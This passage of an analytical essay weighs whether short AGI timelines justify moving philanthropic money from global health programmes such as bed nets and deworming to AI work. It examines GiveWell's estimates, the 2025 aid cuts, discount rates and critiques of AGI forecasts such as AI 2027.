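GiveWell puts a one-in-four chance on a result below the low case and a one-in-four chance on a result above the high case. The last row uses a rule of thumb from GiveWell's 2023 report on nets, in which a 9x campaign saved a life for about $8,000 and a 23x campaign for about $3,000. Both figures imply that saving a life costs roughly $70,000 divided by the multiple.

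For the displacement charge, the cost of saving a life near the bar matters more than the average cost, because the 2023 cut fell on programmes between 6x and 10x. Saving a life through those programmes costs about $7,000 to $11,700, so $750 million would have saved roughly 65,000 to 105,000 lives. A critic who used the DRC cost of $4,100 per life would overestimate the number at more than 180,000.

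Even the smaller range overstates the loss due to AI, because AI was only one reason for the cut. As an illustration, if AI accounted for a quarter of the $750 million, the loss would be about 16,000 to 27,000 lives. It would still take a strong argument to justify so many deaths.

A statement by Coefficient Giving provides a rough check on the table. In December 2025 it said that the more than $1 billion it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations had saved over 100,000 lives. That is about 10,000 lives per $100 million, less than half the table's best guess, partly because the money also paid for programmes that mainly improve lives, such as iron supplements for children in India. The $1 billion and the 100,000 lives are also both minimums. GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) reports results closer to the table. GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects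 it to save 86,000 lives, or about 20,000 per $100 million. None of this is independent evidence, because Coefficient Giving took its number from GiveWell's estimates.

### The aid cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the US government froze its foreign aid. It then cancelled most programmes run by its development agency, USAID, and closed the agency in July. Britain, France and Germany were cutting aid too.

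The effects soon reached the programmes GiveWell knows best. The US had been the largest donor to the Global Fund, which reduced its grants for 2024 to 2026 by about 11% worldwide and cut $35 million from its malaria budget for the DRC. In July 2025 Global Fund staff in the DRC expected to drop net campaigns in two provinces, though by February 2026 they thought they might be able to keep the campaigns. Clinics in Somalia closed or cut their services, and GiveWell recommended $3 million to support them, expecting this to avert more than 550 deaths. In April 2025 GiveWell also paid for urgent preparations for malaria medicine campaigns in six African countries. GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo* (2025) rates those campaigns at 8 to 51 times the value of cash transfers, so some of the work at risk was far above the bar.

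The best-known estimates of the deaths come from models, not from counts of people known to have died. Cavalcanti and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet* in 2025, estimated how death rates had varied with USAID funding in the past, then projected that the cuts, if they lasted, would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including about 4.5 million among children under five. The Gates Foundation published a more modest projection that December, in which deaths of children under five would rise from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, after falling for decades. Cavalcanti and colleagues' figure implies roughly 750,000 extra child deaths a year, several times the rise in the Gates projection, though the two measure somewhat different things.

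An actual count will take time. In many of the affected countries, researchers count child deaths by sending interviewers from house to house to ask mothers about every child they have had. The US government funded most of these surveys until it ended its support in February 2025, so the cuts also damaged the main way of measuring their effects.

Critics say that the cuts made this a particularly bad time to move money or attention away from global health. GiveWell's model supports them on one point. A dollar that a private donor withheld in 2025 was less likely to be replaced than one withheld two years earlier. GiveWell lowers its estimate of the good a donation does to allow for the chance that someone else would have paid for the programme anyway. For the Ituri campaign, it lowered the estimate by 15% before the cuts and by only 5% after them.

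The original decision may still have been reasonable, because Open Philanthropy set its lower level of support in October 2023, when it had no reason to expect the end of USAID. Its successor is easier to fault for not adding to the $100 million it had promised GiveWell for 2025, even though its budget was growing. 80,000 Hours announced its narrower focus two months after the freeze, so its staff could take the cuts into account. No private funder could have replaced all the US money for global health, which had been over $10 billion a year, about forty times the $250 million a year that GiveWell's recommendations had lost since 2022.

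### Whether "proven" is too strong

Critics of the shift often contrast speculative AI work with proven health programmes, though some critics of aid would dispute that the programmes are proven. The economist Angus Deaton argued in *Boston Review* in 2015 that a trial in one place does not show what a programme will do in another, and that when foreigners pay for a country's health services, its government has less need to answer to its own people. The philosopher Leif Wenar, writing in *Wired* in 2024, complained that charities and their evaluators advertise the lives they save and say little about the harm aid can do.

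GiveWell fills gaps in the trial evidence with assumptions. Its *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) draws on a review of seven trials, with 12,589 participants, in which the medicine cut malaria cases by about three-quarters. So few participants died that the results were compatible with anything from a 69% fall in deaths to a 39% rise. GiveWell assumes that malaria deaths fall as much as cases do, which is plausible because severe cases fell by a similar proportion. But a large study of the programme in ordinary use found that cases fell by only 25% to 55%, compared with the 79% that GiveWell assumes for children who take the medicine. GiveWell could not explain the difference and still trusts the trials more.

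GiveWell concedes much of this. It calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and warns donors not to take them literally. In its 2023 report on nets, it also acknowledged paying too little attention to whether its past predictions came true. It has since begun reviewing old grants, and found that one did twice as much good per dollar as expected. Alex Cohen, who leads that work, concluded in a GiveWell webinar (2026) that the estimates behind its grants are "pretty noisy".

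The most informative of these reviews tested the net campaigns in the DRC. Campaigns reach the provinces at different times, and parents don't plan births around them, so researchers could compare children born soon after a campaign with children born shortly before one. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality, close to the fall of up to about 14% implied by GiveWell's model. The 16% estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.107), but the result is stronger when the researchers include all children born after campaigns (p = 0.021). An earlier analysis of the same survey, which GiveWell discussed on its podcast, found a 27% fall, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on the method. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the work and plans to submit it for peer review.

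The same review looked for harm and waste. Interviewers in five provinces heard of people who twisted nets into ropes to tie log barges together, and of a family that got extra nets because its daughter was dating the distributor. They also heard of a distributor who walked 40 kilometres into the forest to bring nets to a religious group that rejects Western medicine but wanted the nets. GiveWell allows for misuse and assumes that 8% of nets in the DRC go missing before delivery. This partly answers Wenar, since GiveWell does look for side effects and subtract them, though often as a rough percentage based on judgement.

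Deaton's objection about government is harder to answer, because a trial that compares households or villages cannot detect a change in how a state treats its citizens. With its 2026 grant, GiveWell will supply about two-thirds of the money for net campaigns in the DRC, and it acknowledges a related risk that other funders will respond by spending less on malaria there. If they do, the grant will save fewer lives than the model predicts.

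Critics of the shift can fairly say trials have proven that nets and malaria medicine prevent malaria. But the number of lives saved per dollar comes from a model, and GiveWell's low estimate for the DRC is about a third of its best guess.

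## Does a short timeline make saving lives now less valuable?

A short timeline is a weaker reason to fund less global health than it appears, because it is only a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and the value of saving a child's life now depends mostly on what AGI then does. GiveWell's estimate of $4,100 per death averted in the DRC assumes that a child who escapes malaria will live an ordinary life. A donor who expects AGI within ten years may doubt this for two opposite reasons. AI might kill everyone, in which case the child gains only a few years, or it might cure malaria and make poor countries rich, in which case the problem may seem likely to end without the donor's help.

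### What a chance of catastrophe takes away

Suppose a child has 60 years ahead of her, and there is a chance q that AI kills nearly everyone in year 10. She lives the full 60 years with probability 1 − q and only 10 years with probability q, so her expected remaining years are

(1 − q) × 60 + q × 10.

That comes to 55 years if q is 10%, and 35 years if q is 50%. The table also shows what a donor would pay for 60 expected years, based on the DRC price. Its last column matters only if AI also brings cures.

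| Chance of catastrophe in year 10 | Expected years | Cost of 60 expected years | Years survivors must live to bring the average back to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | $4,100 | 60 |
| 10% | 55 | $4,500 | 66 |
| 25% | 47.5 | $5,200 | 77 |
| 50% | 35 | $7,000 | 110 |
| 90% | 15 | $16,400 | 510 |

q is the chance that AGI arrives and kills everyone, which is easy to confuse with the chance that it arrives at all. A forecaster who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, should set q at 10%. This lowers the value of saving the child by about 8%.

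The date of the catastrophe has a fairly small effect on the child's life expectancy. If the probability of catastrophe, q, is 10%, moving the catastrophe from year 50 to year 10 shortens her life expectancy by four years, and moving it from year 10 to year 5 shortens it by another six months. Someone whose timeline has shortened, but who thinks catastrophe is no more likely than before, has little reason to value saving the child's life differently.

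Even if q, the chance of catastrophe, were 50%, the best programmes would still clear GiveWell's bar of 6 times its cash benchmark. GiveWell rates the DRC nets at 16 times the benchmark, and they would still be worth about 9 times. That drop is smaller than the gap between GiveWell's best guess for the grant and its low case. At 90%, the nets would fall below the bar, but so would almost everything else in global health, and the nets would still be among the best health programmes a donor could fund. The discount therefore matters only when a donor compares health programmes with other causes.

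### Surviving until the cures

The hopeful version of the inference is flawed because a child who dies of malaria next year gets nothing from a cure that arrives in ten years. By GiveWell's count, more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly of preventable causes. At that rate, more than 40 million would die during a decade of waiting for AI to solve the problem.

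If AI does bring cures, keeping a child alive until then becomes more valuable. Michael St Jules raised this possibility in a 2022 forum discussion about GiveWell's methods. He thought a donor should discount the value of a saved life only for the chance of extinction or global catastrophe. He also thought AI was unlikely to have saved the same child anyway, because the programmes GiveWell recommends take effect within a couple of years of the donation.

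In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, the average would rise to roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). In a more modest case, it rises to 60. Bostrom uses these figures to argue for building superintelligence fairly soon despite a high risk of disaster. He doesn't discuss bed nets, but the same calculation applies to a child with malaria.

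On Bostrom's modest assumption, she gains 20 extra years if she survives. With q at 10%, her life expectancy is then 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10, or 73 years, which is more than she would have had without AI. With q at 50%, it is 45 years. If survivors live 1,400 years, her life expectancy is 705 years even with q at 50%, and saving her is worth far more than GiveWell supposes.

Relying on the 1,400 figure would be unwise. It is so large that it dominates the rest of the calculation, and it raises the value of preventing an AI catastrophe as much as the value of a bed net. The modest case is more useful because it suggests that fairly ordinary medical progress could offset a 10% risk of catastrophe.

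All of this assumes that the cures reach her. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, describes a future in which AI produces decades of biomedical progress in a few years, and the remaining obstacles are regulatory approval and getting treatments to poor people. It also describes a worse future, in which factories move back to rich countries and AI takes over the call-centre and software work that poorer countries sell abroad, so their governments collect less tax and their health systems weaken. In that future, the child would still need a net despite transformative AI, perhaps more than she does now.

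### If change is slow

If AI develops slowly, or spreads slowly to the places where children die of malaria, a child saved now still gets her 60 years of life, and GiveWell's figures need no correction. A donor who had stopped buying nets because they expected AI to make them unnecessary soon would have let children die because of a wrong forecast.

Nobody knows which future is coming, so a donor has to average over them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe in year 10, a 30% chance of cures that add 20 years, and a 50% chance of slow change. The child can then expect to live 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 56 more years, 7% less than if AI did not exist. The drop would be large only if the donor thought catastrophe was likely and expected little benefit from AI.

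### Nets and worms

Timelines matter much more for programmes whose benefits come slowly. Deworming pills can cost as little as 50 cents per child per year. They save few lives, and the case for them is that treated children earn more as adults. A team led by the economist Edward Miguel followed Kenyan schoolchildren for 20 years and found that those who had received sustained treatment had a higher standard of living, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Treating children for worms yields long-term health, economic gains, study says* (2020). If AGI may arrive in five years, it may come before most of the benefit of treating children today.

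GiveWell handles such delays with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year it is delayed. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) set the rate at 4%, so an income gain 20 years away counts for a little under half as much as the same gain today. Of the 4%, 1.7 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer by then, and 0.9 points reflect benefits that compound, such as better nutrition. The other 1.4 points cover the chance that an upheaval, such as a catastrophe or a change in the structure of the economy, prevents the gain. GiveWell applied the rate to income but not to averted deaths.

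The 1.4 points are meant to cover upheavals like transformative AI. In *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, OscarD (2022) argued that the figure was too low for anyone who took AI researchers' forecasts seriously, and used two forecasts to estimate a better one. The researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which implies a 3.8% chance each year if the annual chance is constant. The median forecast in a survey of 738 experts was 2059, which implies 1.9%. After allowing for other upheavals, OscarD suggested total discount rates of about 7% and 5%, respectively. At 7%, deworming does about 45% less good per dollar than GiveWell estimated, and at 5% it does 19% less.

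Forecasts have since shortened. By the same method, a median of five years implies a 13% chance each year and a total discount rate of about 15%. In GiveWell's model, the income gains from deworming start after eight years and last for 40, according to OscarD's companion post, *GiveWell Misuses Discount Rates*. Discounted at 15% a year, those gains lose more than four-fifths of their value.

That is probably too steep. St Jules objected that transformative AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, so it is more likely to arrive than to wipe out a Kenyan worker's gain. Commenters on another forum post, *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, debated the same point. The poster expected AI to bring very fast growth and so make deworming much less attractive. A sceptic replied that industrialisation and computing had reached poor people slowly and unevenly. Someone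 else countered that the Industrial Revolution had probably done more against poverty than any health programme. The sceptic agreed that it had reduced poverty overall, but said that the effect had taken a long time and had been smaller than one might have hoped. The value of deworming depends on when AI changes the incomes of the people who took the pills, which could be decades after AGI.

Uncertainty about the discount rate also raises the value of deworming, because that value rises more when the rate falls than it drops when the rate climbs by the same amount. A donor undecided between 2% and 6% should therefore value deworming about 12% more highly than one who is sure of 4%. Doubt about timelines is not in itself a reason to dismiss programmes whose benefits arrive slowly.

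GiveWell later commissioned a review of its rate from the research group Rethink Priorities. In *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, researched in 2023, Jenny Kudymowa and James Hu recommended 4.3%, mainly because they expected faster economic growth. They kept the 1.4 points for upheaval, with low confidence. An evaluator for The Unjournal (2026), which commissions public reviews of research, also settled on 4.3% and noted "enormous uncertainty about the parameters". An annual chance of 1.4% adds up to about 13% over ten years. People who expect AGI within five years would consider that low, unless they also expect its effects to reach the poor slowly.

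Most of the benefit of bed nets comes soon. GiveWell thinks a net gives effective protection for about two years in most countries, so the deaths it prevents are prevented within that time. Children who avoid malaria may also earn more later. Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2023) found that these later earnings made up 34% of the value of preventing malaria in GiveWell's model at the time. If AI wiped out all such gains, nets would lose about a third of their value, and deworming would lose nearly all of its value. Vaccines also deliver most of their benefit soon, as does azithromycin, an antibiotic that cut child deaths by roughly 14% in a large trial and that Coefficient Giving now pays to give to infants in Burkina Faso. A health donor with a short timeline has good reason to move money from deworming to programmes like these, which would keep it within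 global health.

### Spending the health budget sooner

A short timeline can even be a reason to give more to global health this year. In the 2025 post *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon, a biologist in their thirties, felt drawn to give to global health now and asked whether others felt the same. The biologist reasoned that if superintelligence went horribly, they would not be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it went wonderfully, nobody would need much help by then.

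Suppose a foundation with $100 million for bed nets invests it instead and earns 5% a year after inflation. In ten years it would have about $163 million. But that money would save no lives if a catastrophe had made it impossible to spend or AI had already ended poverty. If saving a life costs the same in ten years as it does today, waiting saves more lives only if the chance that neither happens is above about 61%.

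Some of the replies to ScienceMon questioned whether the future would be so extreme. Caleb Maresca worried that AI might replace most human labour and make existing wealth more valuable. Billions of people could be out of work, and a donor who had saved would have much more to give them. Tristan Cook guessed that money would probably be useless after superintelligence, and favoured giving faster. Maresca's scenario is an exception to the argument for giving quickly, but it holds only if the donor's savings and the need both grow, and the donor is still free to spend the money.

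In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. It used a version of the biologist's argument, but its main reason was the donations it expected in later years. Its modelling suggests that health funders do the most good when they spread their money over time, so that the best opportunities are funded every year. If a lot more money is coming, lives can be saved most cheaply now, before other donors fund the same programmes.

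Coefficient Giving called progress in AI "a secondary factor". If transformative AI arrives safely, the world may become so much richer that health donations are needed less. A higher chance of transformative AI and an earlier date are therefore both reasons to "spend down a fixed pot" of health money faster. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and a senior colleague have different timelines, and they described the implications for health work as "more nuanced" than for AI work. A third factor was that Good Ventures has long preferred to give quickly.

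The two leaders agreed on the increase but not on a date, which suggests that the decision did not depend on a particular forecast. It still depended on AI, though. In its annual letter that March, Coefficient Giving had attributed the coming surge in philanthropy to the AI boom, and in July it added that much of the expected money depends on very volatile assets. If AI companies lose much of their value, the main reason for hurrying weakens, and the second probably does too.

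The argument also applies only to money already reserved for health, and doesn't determine how much should be reserved. A funder with a short timeline will want to spend its AI money quickly too, and when both budgets come from the same fortune, that urgency can increase the competition between them.

### Do health donors ignore timelines?

In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Chris Conrad (2026), who makes grants for alternatives to meat, puts the chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. He complains that most grantmakers outside AI are excited about the money AI might bring them but haven't asked how AI might change the problems they work on. As a warning, he points to 2023 and 2024, when health funders knew that Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning the presidency but did little to prepare for what he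 might do to foreign aid.

His complaint has some support. When GiveWell explained its expansion in July 2026, it cited a bigger research team, larger grants, aid cuts and expected donations, but did not mention AI timelines. Coefficient Giving admits that the vast majority of its work on health and growth "isn't focused on" the possibility of transformative AI. Its call for proposals, meant to begin closing that gap, offers $10 million to $30 million for research and preparation, including work on how health grantmakers should change their priorities. But ignoring timelines may do little harm at a charity that hands out nets, since its best course is much the same whether AGI is five years away or fifty. Ignoring them matters more for deworming, and for slow investments such as clinical trial networks in poor countries, which could determine how soon AI's cures reach the people who need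 them.

A commenter asked Conrad why anyone who had accepted such short timelines would stay in another field. Conrad agreed that people should consider moving and said his advice was for those who had decided not to. He added that experienced health and animal welfare grantmakers might be worse at choosing AI grants than people already working on AI.

Jackson Wagner had made the same objection more sharply some years earlier. He wrote that a health funder who became convinced AGI was imminent, and responded by spending heavily on quick relief instead of trying to influence what was coming, "almost seems like parody". When ScienceMon quoted this to him, Wagner said he had been thinking of very large funders, and that anyone who gives to effective health charities is doing something admirable. He also said that quick relief makes sense even on a large scale for people who are almost certain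 that AI will kill everyone and that nobody can prevent it, because they have little else worth funding.

For everyone else, Wagner's objection is right. Critics can reject the claim that a short timeline makes a child's life hardly worth saving, since a 10% risk of catastrophe removes a twelfth of the value, which cures could restore. But they can't conclude from the arithmetic that AI work is worth less than health work. A 50% chance of catastrophe takes 25 expected years from the child with malaria and from every other child with 60 years ahead. Lowering that chance by one percentage point would give each of them back six months. A short timeline does not settle whether a dollar can buy any such reduction.

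## The sceptics' reasons for not basing decisions on short timelines

A donor can take the dangers of AI seriously and still refuse to move money on the basis of some forecasters' predictions that AGI will arrive soon. Such sceptics don't need to know when AGI will arrive, because they object to how people reached their short timelines and to how much weight funders and career advisers gave them. These objections concern whether a decision was reasonable at the time, so they could still hold even if the forecasts come true.

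### Whose forecasts to trust

Yarrow Bouchard joined the EA movement when it was almost entirely about global poverty, and has become a persistent critic of its views on AI timelines. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Bouchard (2025) hopes that a crash in AI investment will lead the movement to re-examine its thinking. In other forum posts, Bouchard complains that people in EA believe the minority who expect AGI within a few years over the larger number who expect it much later, without giving a principled reason. 80,000 Hours is open to this criticism because it cited insiders at AI companies when it narrowed its work. Those insiders know the technology well, but they also need investors to believe in it.

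Bouchard's main evidence is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at a leading AI venue. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast for that was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

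These answers are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents were told in both questions to consider only what was feasible. A gap of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in how the questions were asked. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking of "tasks" in the abstract.

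The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. Researchers who had to name the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Those who had to give a probability for each of several fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. A funder could therefore take 17, 34 or 93 years from the same survey, so it is equally poor support for a confident short or long timeline.

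Bouchard partly accepts this and calls all AGI forecasts guesses. But Bouchard's own guess is that the chance of AGI before 2033 is well under 0.1%, while the researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027. Anyone who trusts the researchers over the enthusiasts must conclude that Bouchard's figure is far too low.

The other group Bouchard cites is superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. In 2022 one panel of them gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2081. Defenders reply that the panel made these forecasts before ChatGPT, and that skill at predicting next year's elections may not carry over to predicting a new technology decades ahead.

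Newer figures weaken that reply but don't refute it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The superforecasters reached 50% at 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. So people with no stake in the movement, asked after three years of ChatGPT, still expect AGI much later than 80,000 Hours does. But they also see a fair chance of it within 13 years, and they may be too cautious, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on several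 AI tests.

A forum reader raised a more awkward question for the defenders in response to an article that argued for AGI by 2030. The article's author had dismissed the surveyed researchers as unskilled at forecasting, so the reader asked why the article opened with three company heads' predictions. The author answered that the argument didn't rest on them. Even if that's true, a funder who discounts researchers for lacking forecasting skill should discount chief executives at least as heavily, because they lack it too and also have a motive to predict AGI soon.

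### Forecasts that people copy from one another

Bouchard also suspects that much of the evidence for short timelines consists of other people's short timelines, and borrows an image of people sitting in a circle saying ever-smaller numbers to each other. Suppose ten forecasters expect AGI in 2045. One of them studies a new result and changes to 2030, and the other nine, out of respect, move halfway towards the new date. A newcomer who polls the group finds that all ten expect AGI in the 2030s and treats their forecasts as ten independent judgements, although only one forecaster studied the new result.

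A participant in the discussion of *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* notes that people who adopt others' forecasts will find that the typical forecast differs depending on whether they follow AI experts, superforecasters or people on the EA Forum. The participant would prefer to ignore all of them and think the question through afresh.

Most donors can't do that. Those without time to study AI must rely on others, as they do for the effects of bed nets. Forecasters can help by keeping their own judgement separate from what they have absorbed from others. One AI safety researcher, who saw an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, said they quoted numbers close to their own view to avoid "deference cascades".

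It is also hard to tell whether researchers are copying one another's dates or learning from evidence. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier. During that year they read one another's alarmed remarks about chatbots and also used the chatbots themselves, and either could have changed their forecasts. Bouchard's suspicion is therefore a good reason to ask how many of the people quoting a date have evidence of their own, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

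### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known attempt to estimate a date from data is the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company automates its own AI research in 2027, and AI far beyond human ability soon follows. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when this automation might begin by forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

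The simpler of their two methods extends a trend reported by METR, a group that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then finds how long a task can be before an AI's success rate drops below a given level. In early 2025 a leading model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that this length was doubling every 4.5 months and asked how many doublings remained. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would have to manage tasks of about six weeks, or 250 working hours. Lifland set the threshold at ten years, or 20,000 hours, to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work.

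The result depends heavily on whether the doublings keep a steady pace. Both forecasters put the probability of a steady pace at about 50%, and the probability that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before at 40% to 45%. The table shows what each assumption implies.

| Length of task the AI must manage | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
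|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 20,000 hours (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 |

The full model also adds time for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, then moves the date earlier because AI would help with the research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 with this model. After considering influences outside the model, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028 and Lifland gave 2030.

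In the last row of the table, the doubling times start at 4.5 months and shrink by 10% each time. They add up to no more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length by the end of 2028. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this date doesn't depend on how good AI is now. One of titotal's readers changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no particular reason for choosing 10% and treated the figure as certain.

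The model also fitted the past badly. Run backwards by titotal, it implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, though Jurkovic had estimated that help from AI was speeding up part of the research by only 3% to 30%. METR had just 11 data points, and titotal drew two curves through them that fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity and the other reached tasks a few months long. By choosing which points to ignore, titotal could produce six curves that put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never.

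Lifland responded to the critique by offering titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes, and agreed that a graph the team had circulated did not represent the model. But he still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and held that nobody had a better forecast. Where data were missing, he preferred to estimate a factor by judgement than to leave it out. This has some merit, because leaving a factor out amounts to guessing that it has no effect. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of the critique, including its doubts about the accelerating curve, but defends using imperfect models to make decisions.

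The AI Futures Project also argues that if AI will one day outperform people on tasks of every length, the trend must reach infinity at some finite date. Another physicist objected that an AI would only have to beat what one person could do in a working life of about 40 years. The objection is right about the shape of the curve but barely changes the date, because 40 years is only two doublings beyond Lifland's threshold.

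In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, and disclosed a programming error that had moved one median by about nine months. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then replaced the old model and put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Donors can't use a model to decide which year to plan for if its forecast moves by years when its makers revise it. But titotal's critique gives little support to the view that the danger is remote. The simplest of the six curves, which continues METR's long-run trend, reaches Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. titotal endorses none of the curves, and advises people to choose plans that will hold up however AI develops.

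### From capability to impact

METR's trend is about software tasks, and several sceptics doubt that success on such tasks generalises far beyond them. James Fodor, a cognitive science researcher, made this case in 2025 against MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, who had written that AI could surpass the best human researchers in every important cognitive domain within five years. Fodor found that they relied almost entirely on AI's rising scores in coding and science tests. Psychologists check that a test of human ability predicts performance outside the test, but few people had done this for AI, and the results were often poor. Models had seen some of the questions in training, did badly on harder versions of familiar problems, and relied on superficial patterns where a person would reason. On a set of new mathematics problems, all but one of the models scored below 5%. Fodor also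 cited a Danish survey which found that adopting language models had changed workers' pay and hours by less than 1%.

One of the pair replied and conceded a good deal. If AI does a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the researcher speeds up by at most 25%, because the other four-fifths takes just as long. The two men had argued only that AI could greatly accelerate technology once it contributed about as much to research as people do, and neither had meant to predict AGI by 2030.

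Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, expects AI to take about 20 years to automate all the work that people can do remotely. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a crucial disagreement between Erdil and Lifland is about what the benchmarks mean, and someone can expect rapid gains on them and still have a long timeline. Erdil prefers to look at revenue. He estimates that the world's wages for remote work total very roughly $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation.

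Many short timelines assume that AI will first learn to do AI research and then improve itself very quickly. Erdil thinks this unlikely, because research also requires data and a great deal of computing power for experiments, and automated researchers would soon run short of both.

Bouchard objects that Nvidia's sales show what companies spend on AI, not what they get out of it, which seems a fair criticism of the method. But critics of AI spending should also notice that Erdil gives a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years, which people would have called a short timeline before ChatGPT.

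In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing new AI methods from making useful products, and both from the slower process of people and institutions changing how they work. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

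The argument that adoption will be slow is persuasive for hospitals, but less so for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. If the danger begins there, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a capable system is not necessarily a powerful one, because people decide what it may control. The main disagreement is then about whether companies in a race will limit what their systems control, and no benchmark can measure that.

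### What would change anyone's mind?

Bouchard doubts that believers in short timelines will ever admit they were wrong, and gives two examples of similar predictions. Elon Musk predicted fully autonomous Teslas for one year after another from 2016 onwards. Ray Kurzweil predicted full-immersion virtual reality by 2010, and that year he rated his prediction "essentially correct". Someone who expects AGI within five years can also claim in 2030 to have been essentially correct, by pointing to improvements in AI.

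A missed date counts more against a forecaster who was more confident. For example, one forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 90% chance, another 20%, and a sceptic 0.1%. If 2030 passes without AGI, they will have given that outcome chances of 10%, 80% and 99.9%. An onlooker who had trusted all three equally should then trust the sceptic about ten times as much as the most confident forecaster, but only about 1.25 times as much as the one who said 20%.

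A commenter defended the cautious forecaster by comparison with elections, where a candidate given a 40% chance sometimes wins and the forecast was still sound. Bouchard answered that election forecasters publish their methods, whereas an AGI forecast rests mostly on intuition and is almost never tested. Both are right, and the remedy is to make predictions that can be checked sooner. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median expert answer was 2030. An adviser could announce that it will reconsider its position if AI has not reached such a milestone within two years of the predicted date.

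A fall in AI shares, which Bouchard is waiting for, would be a less clear signal. An answer to the forum question *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* distinguishes between finance as something AGI development needs and finance as an indicator of its progress. A crash would support the sceptics only if it showed that customers find AI less useful than investors had hoped. It might instead delay AGI by leaving companies short of money.

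Sceptics should also say what evidence would change their minds. In the comments on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a reader quotes a critic who thinks METR's graph, the best-known measurement in the field, should not change anyone's view at all. A critic who takes that position should name a measurement that would change people's views.

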